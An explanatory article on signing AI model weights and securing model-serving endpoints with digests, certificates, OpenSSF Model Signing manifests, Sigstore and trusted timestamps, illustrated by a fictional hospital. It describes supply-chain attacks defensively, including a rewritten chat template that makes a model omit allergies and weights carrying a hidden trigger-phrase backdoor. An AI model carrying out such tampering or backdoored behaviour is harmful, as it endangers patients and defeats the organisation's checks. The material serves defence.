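# Code-signing certificates and public key infrastructure for model weights and AI service endpoints

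## What signatures and certificates can prove about a running model

Computers normally use digital signatures and certificates to check who produced a file or whose server they have connected to. Phones check a signature before they install an update, and browsers check a certificate before they send a password. Organisations that run AI models now apply the same methods to models, because a model's output does not show which weights (the large tables of numbers that a model acquires in training) produced it. An organisation that tested and approved one set of weights therefore needs separate evidence that the same set is producing the answers.

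Signatures on the model's files supply some of that evidence, and so do the certificates that servers hold for TLS (Transport Layer Security), the protocol that encrypts web traffic and lets a client check which server it has reached. Both systems use the same few pieces of cryptography.

### Digests, signatures and certificates

A hash function takes input of any length and returns a short value of fixed length, called a digest. SHA-256, a common choice, returns 256 bits whether the input is a one-line configuration file or several hundred gigabytes of weights. A digest can therefore stand in for a file, as long as nobody can produce another file with the same digest.

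The difficulty of replacing a model file without changing its digest depends on who is trying. An outsider has to match a digest that is already fixed. A dishonest publisher has more freedom and can prepare a harmless file and a harmful one together, adjusting both until their digests match. *Hash Functions*, a reference page from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), treats both attacks as computationally infeasible for an approved hash function, though the second is easier. For SHA-256, the page gives a strength of 128 bits against the second attack, half the length of the digest, or roughly 2¹²⁸ operations. The older SHA-1 provides less than 80 bits against the same attack, and NIST disallowed it for digital signatures at the end of 2013.

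A digest alone is weak evidence of origin, since anyone able to swap a file on a download site can probably swap the digest printed beside it. A digital signature deals with this by means of a key pair: a private key, which the signer keeps secret, and a matching public key, which anyone may have. NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* (2023) sets out the procedure. For a file m, the signer's software computes the digest H(m) and combines it with the private key to produce a signature s. The verifier receives a file m′, which may or may not be the original, computes H(m′), and tests it against s with the public key. If anyone has changed even one bit of the file, or made the signature with another private key, the test fails. (One of the three algorithm families in the standard, EdDSA, normally works on the message itself instead of its digest, but the verifier learns the same thing.)

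NIST's glossary entry for *digital signature* lists authenticity, integrity and non-repudiation among the protections a signature provides. Non-repudiation means that signers cannot easily disown what they signed. The entry excludes confidentiality, so anyone who obtains a signed model can still read its weights. A signature's protections depend on the private key staying secret, because a thief who copies it can make signatures that verifiers cannot distinguish from the owner's.

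A valid signature alone does not establish who owns the key. NIST points out that anyone with a valid key pair can sign a message and claim to be the President of the United States, and the signature will verify. To link the key reliably to a name, the verifier needs a certificate, which is a signed statement, usually in the X.509 format, that a public key belongs to a named person, organisation, domain or piece of software for a stated period. A certificate authority (CA) issues and signs certificates. Before signing, a careful CA checks the applicant's identity and asks for proof that the applicant holds the private key. Without that proof, someone could have their own name attached to another party's public key and then claim the other party's signatures as their own.

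*PKIX Certificate and CRL Profile* (Cooper, 2008), the specification that adapts X.509 for internet software, notes that certificates can travel through untrusted servers and sit in unsecured storage because the recipient can check the issuer's signature and the validity dates.

To check the CA's signature, though, the recipient needs the CA's public key, which may itself arrive in a certificate from another CA. The resulting chain of trust ends at a trust root, a public key or certificate that the verifier accepts without further proof. Browsers and operating systems come with a list of trust roots. An organisation can also install its own, and Cooper sees some advantage in starting from a CA in the user's own domain, since in some environments that domain is the most trusted. Somebody has to decide which trust roots to accept, and every check further down the chain depends on that decision.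 Public key infrastructure (PKI) consists of the authorities, rules and software that issue, renew, check and revoke certificates.

### Certificates for files and certificates for servers

A code-signing certificate identifies who vouches for a set of files. An endpoint certificate, the TLS certificate a server presents to clients, identifies who controls the server's name. The two are easy to confuse because they share the X.509 structure and can use the same algorithms, but they contain different names, and a certificate authority checks different things before issuing each.

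The CA/Browser Forum's *Latest Code Signing Baseline Requirements* (2026) govern publicly trusted certificates for software. The Forum is a voluntary organisation of certificate authorities and suppliers of browsers and similar software. A code-signing certificate must contain the publisher's verified legal name, but the requirements state explicitly that it does not identify any particular piece of software. A publisher can therefore use one certificate to sign version 2 of a model, version 3, and a test build that it never meant to release. Only the signature ties the publisher to particular bytes. Weights are mostly data, not programs, but they still count as code under the Forum's definition, which covers any contiguous set of bits that someone can sign with a code-signing key.

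The CA/Browser Forum's *Latest Baseline Requirements* cover certificates that authenticate servers reachable through the internet. The certificate authority's main task is to establish that the applicant controls the domain name. It does not check who wrote the software on the server.

The extended key usage (EKU) field in an X.509 certificate separates the two uses by listing permitted purposes, each with its own numeric identifier. The purpose is serverAuth for a TLS server and codeSigning for signed software. According to Cooper, if the field is present, the certificate may be used only for the purposes it lists. The field imposes no limit if it is absent or includes the special entry anyExtendedKeyUsage, so an application may refuse any certificate that does not name the exact purpose it expects. A separate, coarser field, key usage, restricts the basic operations a key may perform, and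 a certificate may be used only for purposes that satisfy both fields.

The CA/Browser Forum requires publicly trusted code-signing certificates to list codeSigning and forbids them from listing serverAuth or anyExtendedKeyUsage. It also requires the certificate of a CA that issues TLS server certificates to list serverAuth and forbids it from listing codeSigning.

Separating server certificates from code-signing certificates limits what an attacker can do with a stolen server key. A web server has to use its private key all day on a machine that faces the network, whereas a publisher can keep a signing key locked away and take it out only for releases. If a program that loads models accepted any certificate from a CA it trusted, an attacker who stole a minor web server's key could sign a doctored model with it, and the program would load the model. *X.509 Certificate Extended Key Usage (EKU)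 for Configuration, Updates, and Safety-Critical Communication* describes a similar weakness in devices that receive signed configuration files. Such a device could accept a new list of trust roots from a service whose certificate was meant for signing code, or had no EKU field. The document defines new, narrower purposes to prevent this. These restrictions work only if the verifying software checks the EKU field.

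Neither set of Forum rules covers organisations that run a PKI only for internal use. Such an organisation has to set the EKU field on its own certificates and make sure its software checks it.

### A hospital and its approved model

A fictional hospital uses a model from an outside publisher to draft discharge letters from clinical notes. Staff test version 3, approve it, and store it in the hospital's model registry, an internal library of models. A server loads the model from the registry and answers requests sent to an internal address by clients, the programs doctors use to write up their patients. The hospital runs its own CA and has installed that CA's root certificate on its machines.

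"Version 3" here means the model artifact, which is all the files that determine the model's behaviour. These include the weights, the configuration, the tokenizer (which splits text into the units the model processes), the chat template (which formats instructions and questions as input for the model) and any loading code. Altering the chat template can change the model's output even if the weights stay the same.

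When a doctor's program receives a draft letter, the hospital can attribute it to version 3 only if four links hold:

1. The publisher made these files.
2. The hospital approved them.
3. The server loaded them.
4. The client reached that server.

The files reach the hospital through a download site that the publisher may not control. Anyone with write access to that site, or later to the registry's disks, could replace the real weights with altered ones. The publisher's signature exposes the swap because the digests no longer match. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes an open format that covers all of a model's files with one signature. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper from the industry's Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), describes the risk from a malicious distributor as completely eliminated. That is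 fair only if the hospital checks the signature, refuses unsigned files, and confirms that the signature is in the publisher's name, since a stranger could validly sign altered weights in their own name.

According to CoSAI, a signature protects model weights only between signing and verification. If an insider at the publisher alters the weights after training but before they are signed, the altered weights will carry a genuine signature. CoSAI therefore advises producers to sign as early as possible and to sign again at publication.

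Suppose the publisher releases version 4 and someone at the hospital copies it into the registry. The publisher's signature is valid and the files are unaltered, but nobody at the hospital has tested them. The signature can't show that this version is unapproved, because approval is the hospital's decision. An old version with a known fault would pass the same check. The hospital therefore needs its own signed record that approves version 3 by its digest. CoSAI treats such records as claims, in which an identified party attests that a model has a given digest, came from a given process, or has some property such as a test score. The hospital decides which parties to believe, and about what. A signature does not make a claim true, so an approval based on poor testing will still verify. CoSAI states that signing does not guarantee performance, fairness, or robustness.

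Correct files in the registry don't help if the server loads something else. For example, an engineer might have copied experimental weights to the server's local disk, and the loading program might read from that disk first without checking signatures. Every signature in the registry would still be valid, so an auditor who looked only there would find nothing wrong. CoSAI recommends that consumers verify a model straight after download and, ideally, again just before loading it from disk into memory. This reduces the risk considerably, but outsiders must still trust the server's operator, because the check runs on the operator's machine and an operator who can replace the weights can probably also disable the check. Remote attestation, a hardware-signed report of what a protected machine has loaded, is the main attempt to give outsiders better evidence.

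The last link fails if an impostor server answers in place of the real one. An attacker inside the hospital's network might redirect requests to another machine, which could return altered letters or collect the clinical notes. The endpoint certificate protects against this. When a connection starts, the server presents its certificate and proves that it holds the matching private key. The client checks that the certificate bears the name it asked for and leads back to the hospital's trust root. An impostor can copy the certificate, which is public, but cannot complete the proof without the key. The defence fails if the attacker steals the key, the CA issues a certificate to the wrong party, or a developer has switched off certificate checks in the client to silence an error message.

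A valid endpoint certificate contains a name, a public key, validity dates, an issuer and a list of permitted uses, but no digest of any weights, so it can't show which model the server has loaded. If the hospital's staff restart the server with version 2, or with the engineer's experimental weights, the certificate remains valid and the doctors' programs connect as before.

Adding the model's digest to the certificate would not solve this by itself, because a CA normally cannot inspect a server's memory and the operator can change the model a minute after receiving the certificate. For publicly trusted certificates, the CA/Browser Forum forbids extensions that would mislead people about what the CA has verified. Its example is a certificate that says the private key is stored on a smart card when the CA has no way to check. The same ban would seem to cover a model digest. The hospital's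 internal CA does not have to follow the Forum's rules, but it is no better able to inspect the server than a public CA.

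## Hashing and signing a model made of many files

A digital signature covers a single sequence of bytes, but a model is usually a directory of several files. If a publisher signed each file separately, every signature would still verify when someone put the configuration from version 2 next to the weights from version 3, a drawback that Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) points out. Signing a single archive of all the files would prevent such mixing, but the publisher would have to redistribute the whole archive, which may be hundreds of gigabytes, to correct one line of the configuration.

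OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) signs a manifest, which lists each of the model's files with its digest. One signature covers the whole list, so the files have to match as a set. When the publisher corrects a file, it sends out that file and a new signature, and users keep the unchanged files.

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) developed the format with several companies. Google (2025), with NVIDIA and the security company HiddenLayer, announced the first stable version of the signing software that April. In June, Maruseac and colleagues formalised its signature format as OMS. The reference software is a Python package named model-signing. Its code is hosted under Sigstore, an open-source signing system that also provides one of the signing methods.

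### From a directory to one signature file

The software first lists the files in the model's directory, skipping anything on an ignore list. By default, this list contains only .git, .github, .gitattributes and .gitignore, which belong to Git, a system for tracking versions of files, and don't affect the model. Publishers can add other paths, such as README.md, according to Sigstore's documentation of the hashing code, *model_signing.hashing*. If the software finds a symbolic link, which is a directory entry that points to a file elsewhere, it stops with an error unless the publisher has explicitly allowed links.

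It then calculates a digest for every listed file. SHA-256 is the default hash function, with BLAKE2 and BLAKE3 as alternatives. Suppose that version 3 of the hospital's model had only three files. With invented digests, cut to four characters, its manifest would be:

| File | SHA-256 digest |
|---|---|
| config.json | 5e1b |
| weights-1.safetensors | a94c |
| weights-2.safetensors | 07d2 |

The manifest goes into an in-toto statement. In-toto is an open framework for signed claims about software, and its statements have four fields. The `_type` field gives the version of the statement format, `subject` identifies what the claim is about, `predicateType` gives the kind of claim, and `predicate` contains the claim. For an OMS signature, the predicate type ends in "signature/v1.0".

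The package's documents disagree about where the manifest belongs, which matters to anyone writing their own verifier. The README of Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025) describes the subject as a list of file paths and digests. Sigstore's *model_signing*, the code documentation for the same version, puts the list in the predicate. *Model Transfer and Attestation Lifecycle*, a proposal by ralphbean on the project's issue tracker, fits the second description because its subject is a single root hash for the whole model. Under that description, the subject in the hospital's example would be one overall digest, say b71e, and the predicate would contain the three rows of the table.

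An early experiment shows why the position of the list matters. In *Add in-toto format with hashes of shards as subjects*, Maruseac listed every piece of every file as a separate subject and warned that general-purpose verifiers might only check whether a given digest appears somewhere in the list. Such a verifier could miss a deleted file, two files with swapped names, or two pieces in the wrong order. The OMS software avoids this by comparing complete lists, including names.

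Next, the software wraps the statement in a DSSE envelope (Dead Simple Signing Envelope), so that the statement and its signature travel in one file. JFrog's *Evidence Envelope* shows the fields for an in-toto statement. The field `payload` contains the statement, encoded as plain text, `payloadType` gives its format, and `signatures` contains the signature itself (`sig`) and a name for the key (`keyid`). The private key signs a string that combines the payload type t and the payload p with the length of each:

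```
PAE(t, p) = "DSSEv1" + " " + len(t) + " " + t + " " + len(p) + " " + p
```

Because the type is part of the signed string, an attacker can't pass off a signed payload as a different kind of document. The lengths determine where each part ends.

Finally, the software writes a Sigstore bundle, a JSON file often named model.sig. It contains the envelope under `dsseEnvelope` and, under `verificationMaterial`, the public key or certificates needed to check the signature. The signature is "detached", or stored in its own file beside the model, so programs that don't support OMS can still load the model.

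### Checking the files against the manifest

To verify a model, the software reads the bundle, checks the signature on the envelope, and extracts the signed manifest. It then hashes the files on disk, using the settings recorded at signing, and compares the new manifest with the signed one. Verification succeeds only if the signature is valid and the manifests match.

The package has default settings for hashing and signing, but the person verifying the model has to supply the public key, root certificate or login identity they expect. The key inside the bundle would be useless as a default because it may be an attacker's.

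If someone at the download site alters a few numbers in weights-2.safetensors, the hospital's software still verifies the publisher's signature because the manifest is unchanged. It then computes the altered file's hash as c3f8, finds 07d2 in the signed manifest, and rejects the model. If the attacker also changes the manifest entry to c3f8, the hashes match but the signature check fails.

Suppose the attacker leaves all three files alone and adds a fourth, loader.py, hoping the server will run it. Every signed digest still matches, but verification fails because the new manifest has an entry that the signed one lacks. Verification also fails if a file is missing. In Red Hat's demonstration, deleting config.json from a signed model produced the error "Signature mismatch", although the signature was valid.

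Version 1.1 of the package added an option, `--ignore_unsigned_files`, that makes the software ignore extra files. This is convenient for people who keep notes in the same directory, but the software would also ignore loader.py. The hospital should use the option only if it knows exactly which files its server reads.

A file that the publisher left out of the manifest is the most dangerous case, because verification succeeds. For example, the publisher might have put a fourth file in the original release, chat_template.jinja, on the ignore list, thinking it was documentation. The manifest would then contain no digest for it. According to Sigstore's *Releases*, the package's release notes, signatures made since version 1.1 record which files the signer ignored, and the verifying software can skip the same files automatically. Anyone with access to the download site could then rewrite the template,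 for example to tell the model to leave allergies out of discharge letters, without causing an error. Before approving a model, the hospital should therefore compare the manifest with the list of files its server opens.

Verification can fail even when nobody has tampered with the model. IBM's *Signature verification*, which gives instructions for checking IBM's own models, tells users to fetch the large weight files with Git LFS first. A copy made with Git alone may contain only short placeholder files, whose digests can't match. It is more serious when a failed check is reported as a success. Version 1.0 of the command-line tool could report that verification had passed, and return a success code, after the check had failed. A deployment script that relied on the code would then have loaded an altered model. Version 1.0.1 fixed the bug.

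Users may also confuse this procedure with the checksum tests that many download tools run. According to NVIDIA's *Model Signature Verification*, NVIDIA's model containers automatically compare downloaded files with internal checksums, while users run the signature check themselves to confirm that NVIDIA published the model.

### Signing with a key, a certificate or a login

OMS does not require any particular kind of signing key. A publisher can use a bare key pair, a certificate that chains to a public or private CA, or Sigstore, where the publisher logs in and receives a certificate valid for about ten minutes. Sigstore's *model_signing.signing* hashes the files, builds the statement, passes it to whichever signer the publisher has selected, and writes the result. With the same hashing settings, the manifest is identical for every signer.

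The three kinds of bundle differ in the verification material they contain and in what the recipient must already know. With a bare key, the bundle contains only the public key, so the hospital must have obtained that key from the publisher separately. With a certificate, the bundle contains the certificate chain, and the hospital needs the root certificate. A Sigstore bundle contains a short-lived certificate and a record from a public log, and the hospital must know the publisher's login identity and which company runs the login service.

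This flexibility was a concession to organisations that already had signing systems. In OpenSSF's July 2026 interview *Signing the Future*, Mihai Maruseac, who leads the foundation's working group on AI and machine learning, recommended Sigstore because signers have no long-term key to protect or revoke. He described support for the older methods as a stopgap for those who haven't adopted Sigstore.

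### Changes since version 1.0

Some early adopters built on one of several test formats before the format was stable, and version 1.0, released in April 2025, broke compatibility with their signatures. Version 1.0.1 could verify the old signatures again because it reproduced the behaviour of version 0.2, including its bugs. Version 1.1, released in October 2025, added support for signing keys held in hardware devices, private Sigstore installations and BLAKE3.

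The format was published separately from the Python code partly in response to that episode. The separation also lets other developers write compatible tools in languages such as Go, C++ or Rust, which suit container systems and high-performance model servers better than Python does.

An OMS signature currently covers only one of the claims CoSAI describes, the one about the model's digest. A test score or a record of how someone quantized the model requires its own statement, stored in a separate file. Maruseac expected that a model with a long history could end up with a few weight files and tens of signature files. As of July 2026, version 1.2 was due soon, and the working group was designing a version 2 that would keep all the statements in one file and still support existing signatures.

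The initial proposal for version 2 was a text file with one signed statement per line. Maruseac pointed out that somebody could delete a line, such as an unfavourable test result, and the remaining statements would all still verify, so a reader would not know that anything was missing. Signing model files one at a time has the same flaw. The working group had not settled on a solution.

### How long hashing takes

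Signing takes a fraction of a second because the private key signs only a short statement. Almost all the time goes into hashing, which requires reading every byte of the model. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (Spoczynski and Melara, 2025) reports that SHA-256 verification of a 100 GB model takes several minutes on an ordinary processor. Larger models take proportionally longer, and a server that checks its files before loading them must repeat the hashing at every start.

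SHA-256 is slow on large files because it works serially. It divides the input into blocks m₁, m₂, …, and updates an internal state with each block in turn:

hᵢ = f(hᵢ₋₁, mᵢ)

The processor can't start hashing block 2 until it has finished block 1, so extra processor cores don't speed up the hashing of a single file. They can hash several files at once, though, which the OMS software does by default. Red Hat reports that the model hub Hugging Face recommends splitting weights into files of about 20 GB. A 300 GB model would then have 15 files, and a machine with enough cores could hash them all in roughly the time needed for one.

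The software can also divide files into 1 GB shards and hash each shard separately. The same model would then produce about 300 independent tasks, but the manifest would be longer. With either method, hashing can't go faster than the disk can read the data. For slow hard drives, the documentation suggests that BLAKE3, which normally works in parallel, may run faster with a single worker.

A hash tree, or Merkle tree, removes the serial dependency altogether. It hashes every block independently, then hashes the resulting digests in pairs, and repeats until one digest is left:

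parent = H(left child ‖ right child)

The final digest, called the root, depends on every block. If one block changes, only the digests between that block and the root need recalculating. A 300 GB model split into 8,192-byte blocks has about 37 million blocks, but only 26 levels of pairing above each one.

Graphics processors (GPUs), which already run the models, suit this structure because they perform thousands of small calculations at once. *Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) hashes weights after they arrive in GPU memory. Each GPU thread hashes one block of 8,192 bytes, and a second program combines the digests in pairs. The main complication is that a model's layers are scattered across GPU memory. Copying them into one continuous region makes hashing simple but doubles the memory needed. The version that was usually fastest leaves the layers in place and uses a lookup table to tell each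 thread where its block starts.

Gan and Ghodsi compared this version with Sigstore's hashing on a 64-core processor and measured speedups of 11 to 269 times. The highest speedup was for SHA3, a hash function that OMS doesn't offer. Sentry's advantage was smaller for SHA-256, at 1.1 to 30 times across all its designs and test models, because modern processors have special instructions for that function. The SHA-256 range is the relevant one for a publisher using OMS with its default settings.

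The tests also used models that are small by current standards. The largest, GPT2-XL, has 1.6 billion parameters and took up to 26 seconds to hash on the processor, depending on the hash function. Sentry aimed to be compatible with NVIDIA's GPUDirect, which can load files straight from storage into GPU memory, but the test machine ran GPUDirect in a mode that still routed data through the processor's memory. The results therefore don't show how fast the complete system would be on a direct path.

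Sentry uses the same containers as OMS, but its digests aren't interchangeable with those in an OMS manifest. The root of a SHA-256 tree differs from the plain SHA-256 digest of the same bytes, so the publisher would have to sign the root as well. Sentry's model hash covers only the weights in GPU memory, so the hospital would still need to check the configuration, tokenizer and chat template some other way. When signing, Sentry copies the private key into GPU memory, which would rule out hardware devices that never release their keys.

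Gan and Ghodsi assume that an attacker can alter a model at any point before it reaches GPU memory, whether in transit, on the hub or on the user's disk. They trust the machines that sign and verify, and the certificate system behind them. Under those assumptions, Sentry would detect an intruder's changes to weights in the hospital's registry, but not tampering by an administrator who modified Sentry itself to report success.

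Spoczynski and Melara, of Intel Labs, want to protect the verification as well. When the main processor verifies the weights and then sends them to the GPU, an attacker who can interfere with the transfer may replace them after the check. Their design hashes and runs the model on the same GPU, inside a boundary that Intel's TDX technology would isolate from the rest of the machine, including the software that manages its virtual machines. They therefore consider a stronger attacker than Sentry's, one who may control part of the host computer.

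Most of that extra protection depends on hardware that was not yet available. According to the paper, GPU hashing and PyTorch integration were available in 2025, but hardware attestation and tamper-proof verification required a later Intel feature, TDX Connect. Until then, the design makes checks faster but does not improve the defence against a dishonest operator.

Spoczynski and Melara's speed claims also need care. They say that GPU hashing cuts signing time from minutes to seconds, which is plausible given Sentry's results. They also promise less than a millisecond of delay per gigabyte, which would require hashing more than 1,000 GB per second. They put GPU memory speed at 1,000 GB per second or more, so the hashing would have to keep pace with the memory itself.

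### Signed files that run code

Whether a signed file is safe to open depends partly on its format. PyTorch models have traditionally used pickle, Python's general format for saving objects. A pickle file is a sequence of instructions for rebuilding those objects, and the instructions can include function calls. Loading a malicious file can therefore run commands on the server.

Signing doesn't change this. If an insider at the publisher hides a command in a pickle file before the release, the file will carry a genuine signature, just as it would if the insider had altered the weights. The hospital will know whose key signed the file, which may help an investigation but won't stop the command. By default, recent versions of PyTorch restrict what a pickle file may call, which reduces the risk.

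The safetensors format avoids the problem because it has no way to express a function call, so a correctly written loader has nothing to execute. A file begins with the length of its header, then the header, which lists the name, number type, shape and position of each table of weights. The rest is raw numbers.

Safetensors protects only the loading of the weights. A model's directory may also contain Python code that the server runs separately, and the weights can encode harmful behaviour, such as a response to a hidden trigger phrase. Maruseac notes that nobody can tell from the weights whether a model is malicious, and that users find out only when they run it.

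The format also affects when the files must be checked. The hospital must verify pickle files before any program loads them, because loading a pickle file can run commands stored in it. A system like Sentry, which hashes the weights once they are in GPU memory, would detect an altered pickle file only after its commands had run.

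## Code-signing certificates and long-lived signing keys

A publisher that signs models with a bare key or an ordinary certificate normally keeps the same private key for months or years and has to protect it throughout. The publisher can get the certificate from a public CA or issue it from its own CA.

### Obtaining a publicly trusted certificate

Under the CA/Browser Forum's requirements, the CA must first confirm an organisation's legal identity and address through a government agency, a reliable database, a site visit, or a letter from someone such as a lawyer or accountant. It then contacts the organisation, using details it must verify independently of the person applying, to confirm that this person has the authority to apply. If the organisation is less than three years old, the CA also checks the person's own identity, for example from a passport.

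Extended validation (EV) certificates require further checks, including evidence that the organisation does business at a physical address. These checks give the CA more chances to notice a shell company. Windows used to treat programs signed with EV certificates more favourably, but according to the Forum's Code Signing Certificate Working Group (2024), its SmartScreen feature, which warns about suspicious downloads, doesn't distinguish between EV and ordinary certificates.

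The CA/Browser Forum's *2026-03-12 Minutes of the Code Signing Certificate Working Group* (2026) record two complaints from Microsoft about this process. Microsoft said that CAs still rely on phone calls, although fraudsters can now imitate voices with AI. It also said that, in effect, only organisations receive certificates, with no clear path for individual developers or open-source projects. Someone who publishes a fine-tuned model in their spare time would probably have to sign it another way.

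The publisher also needs a key pair. Since June 2023, the Forum has required publishers to generate and store the private key in a tamper-resistant device that does the signing internally. Large devices of this type are usually called hardware security modules (HSMs). The device must be certified to a standard such as the US government's FIPS 140-2 Level 2. It can be a USB token, an HSM at a cloud provider, or equipment run by a signing service that holds the key for the publisher.

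The certificate authority (CA) must verify that the publisher's signing key is kept in secure hardware. Some devices produce a signed statement, called a key attestation, that they generated the key and will not export it. The CA may also ship a device with a key already on it, or accept an auditor's report.

A USB token is slow, but this hardly matters because it signs only a short statement, while an ordinary computer hashes the model weights. The token makes the key hard to copy, but it can't verify that a signing request is legitimate. An attacker who takes over the attached computer may be able to use it to sign a doctored model. The publisher can end that attack by unplugging the token, whereas a thief with a copied key can keep signing elsewhere.

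Once these checks are complete, the CA issues the certificate. At renewal, it may reuse identity checks up to 825 days old for an ordinary certificate, and generally up to 398 days old for an EV certificate.

### The 460-day limit

Public code-signing certificates used to last up to 39 months. The CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot CSC-31* (2025) cut the maximum to 460 days, about 15 months, for certificates issued from 1 March 2026. Microsoft employees proposed the change, and it passed without opposition, with seven certificate authorities voting for it and two abstaining. The current version of the requirements, 3.11.0 from June 2026, keeps the limit.

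The ballot gives no reason for the change, but the Code Signing Certificate Working Group had discussed one in February 2024. A CA that revokes a certificate may invalidate every signature made with it, including those on harmless software, so a longer validity period puts more signatures at risk. A publisher releasing one model a month could sign 39 models with a single certificate under the old limit and about 15 under the new one.

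The CA/Browser Forum's *2024-05-29 Minutes of the Code Signing Certificate Working Group* (2024) show that Ian McMillan of Microsoft favoured a maximum certificate lifetime of 15 months, so that publishers would get used to renewing three months early. Others in the group preferred 398 days, to match the limit for TLS certificates. Code-signing certificates take longer to renew than TLS certificates because the CA may have to post a physical token and the publisher has to test it.

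A shorter limit also helps when nobody notices a theft. Encryption Consulting, a security company, points out that a stolen key could remain trusted for the full 39 months unless someone caught the theft and revoked the certificate.

This benefit depends on the publisher changing its key as well as its certificate. At the May 2024 meeting, Bruce Morton of the certificate authority Entrust noted that the requirements set no limit on how long a publisher may use a signing key, and version 3.11.0 still sets none. If a publisher puts its old key into a new certificate, a thief who copied the key can keep signing with it for another 15 months.

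Certificates issued under the old limit will also take time to disappear. DigiCert's *Moving to 459-day validity for public Code Signing certificates* (2025) confirms that they remain trusted until they expire, which will be in May 2029 for any issued at the end of February 2026 with the full 39 months. DigiCert's own maximum is 459 days, one day below the new limit, to avoid exceeding it by accident.

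### Public CA, private CA or bare key

| Option | Who can verify | What they need in advance | What a stolen signing key allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public CA | Anyone who trusts the CA's root | The publisher's exact name, and the root if their software lacks it | Signing in the publisher's name until the certificate expires or the CA revokes it |
| Private CA | Anyone who has the organisation's root certificate | The root, and the signer's name if the CA serves several teams | Signing in that signer's name until the certificate expires or the organisation revokes it |
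| Bare key pair | Anyone who has the public key | The public key, from a source they trust | Signing until every verifier stops accepting the key |

A public CA is most useful for ordinary programs, because operating systems already include its root certificate and check for certificates it issued. Windows, for example, checks the signature on a downloaded program and may warn the user or block the program if the signature is missing or invalid.

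Common model loaders do not appear to check weights this way. In a demonstration Red Hat published in April 2025, the user verifies the model with a separate command, which they can skip. Red Hat mentioned automatic checks in Kubernetes, a system for running software on many servers, only as a future possibility. OMS users also have to supply the root certificate themselves, so model publishers lack much of the convenience that a public CA offers sellers of Windows programs.

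With a public CA, the hospital has to check the publisher's name as well as the root, because the CA's other customers have certificates under the same root. Even the right name doesn't guarantee that the publisher made the signature. Members of the CA/Browser Forum (2025) discussed reports that code-signing certificates were on sale on the dark web before anyone had confirmed misuse. Certificates are public, so the buyers were presumably paying for the use of the private keys. A fraudster might also persuade a CA to issue a certificate in the publisher's name. A public log of code-signing certificates might help publishers notice this. The Forum's working group considered such a log in 2024, but was still defining the problem it should solve.

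A private CA suits an organisation that signs models for its own servers. The hospital has already installed its own root on its machines, so it could sign internal models without buying anything. It would also decide how long certificates last and whether keys need special hardware. Outsiders would first have to obtain the hospital's root and decide whether to trust it. The root's private key needs more protection than any one signing key, because a thief who had it could issue certificates in any name and the hospital's machines would accept them. Organisations therefore often keep the root key offline and use it only to certify a second CA for everyday work.

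A bare key is the simplest option and removes the risk that a CA will certify an impostor. However, it has no expiry date, and no CA can revoke it. If someone steals it, the publisher has to reach everyone who uses it and persuade them to remove it. Red Hat also lists self-signed certificates, which add a name and dates to a key, but no outside CA confirms those details. Users have to obtain these certificates in advance, as they would a bare key.

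### Trusted timestamps

Models can stay in use long after the certificates behind their signatures expire. Suppose the publisher's certificate runs for the full 460 days, from 1 April 2026 to 4 July 2027, and the publisher signs version 3 on 1 June 2026. The hospital is still running that version on 1 June 2029, when a server restarts and checks the signature again, nearly two years after the certificate expired.

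The signature still verifies mathematically, but it doesn't show when the publisher signed. Someone who found the publisher's old USB token in 2028 could have set their computer's clock back to 2026 and made an equally good signature. A cautious verifier would therefore have to reject both signatures.

A trusted timestamp supplies the missing date. After signing the manifest, the publisher's software hashes the signature s and sends the digest H(s) to a timestamp authority, which never sees the model. The authority adds the time t from its own clock, signs the two together, and returns the result:

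```
token = Sign(authority's key, [H(s), t])
```

The publisher stores the timestamp token with the signature, in a format defined by the internet standard RFC 3161. The CA/Browser Forum requires every CA that issues public code-signing certificates to run a timestamping service and to synchronise the service's clock with an official time source at least once a day. It also requires CAs to recommend timestamping to publishers, but doesn't require publishers to use it.

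In 2029 the hospital's software has to check five things:

1. The files match the manifest, and the signature s is valid under the public key in the publisher's certificate.
2. The digest in the token equals H(s). Otherwise someone could have copied the token from another signature.
3. The authority's signature on the token is valid, and its certificate leads to a trusted root and permits timestamping.
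4. The time t falls between 1 April 2026 and 4 July 2027.
5. The publisher's certificate has the right name and permitted use and leads to a trusted root, and the CA has not revoked it with effect from before t.

Version 3 passes because its timestamp is dated 1 June 2026. Whoever found the old USB token in 2028 could get only a 2028 timestamp, which fails the fourth check.

A timestamp proves that a signature existed by a given time, although the signature may be older. A publisher that forgot to timestamp a model's signature can therefore add a timestamp later, as long as the certificate is still valid.

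The system depends on nobody being able to forge old timestamps. An authority's certificate may last 135 months, a little over 11 years, so that people can keep checking its tokens. If the private key stayed in use all that time, someone who stole it in the tenth year could produce tokens dated to the first. The CA/Browser Forum therefore allows the authority to use each key for only 15 months. If the certificate lasts longer than 15 months, the authority must also remove the key from its hardware within 18 months of the certificate's issue. The Code Signing Certificate Working Group wanted old keys destroyed so that nobody could use one "to travel through time". *Ballot CSC 26* (2024) tightened the protection of timestamping keys, and some of the CA keys that certify them must now stay offline.

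Publishers can also choose to have signatures expire. If a certificate contains the optional Lifetime Signing OID entry, its signatures become invalid when the certificate expires, even if they have timestamps. The entry is meant for test software, so publishers should check that release certificates don't contain it.

Model publishers who sign with ordinary certificates may have to arrange timestamps themselves. In Red Hat's description of OMS, a bundle signed through Sigstore includes a timestamp, but one signed with an ordinary certificate has only the certificate chain as verification material. These publishers should find out whether their tools can add a timestamp and whether their users' tools will check it. If not, they could supply the timestamp as a separate file with instructions for checking it.

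A bare key has no expiry date, so its signatures don't need timestamps to stay valid, but timestamps are still useful if the key is stolen. If the publisher knows roughly when the thief got the key, users can keep the models signed before that date and reject later ones.

### Replacing a signing key

The publisher should have a new key working before its certificate expires on 4 July 2027. DigiCert lets customers renew up to 90 days early, so the publisher can renew from 5 April. If it generates a new key and renews then, both keys will have valid certificates for about three months.

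Some users won't have to do anything during those months. If the hospital's software accepts any valid certificate that has the publisher's name and chains to the chosen root, it will accept the new key immediately. If it accepts only one particular certificate or bare key, staff must add the new one before the next release arrives, or the software will reject a genuine model.

Before changing signing keys, the publisher can announce the new public key and sign the announcement with the old one, so users can check where it came from. This works only for a planned change. If the old key is stolen, the thief could sign an announcement just as convincingly, and the publisher would need another way to reach its users.

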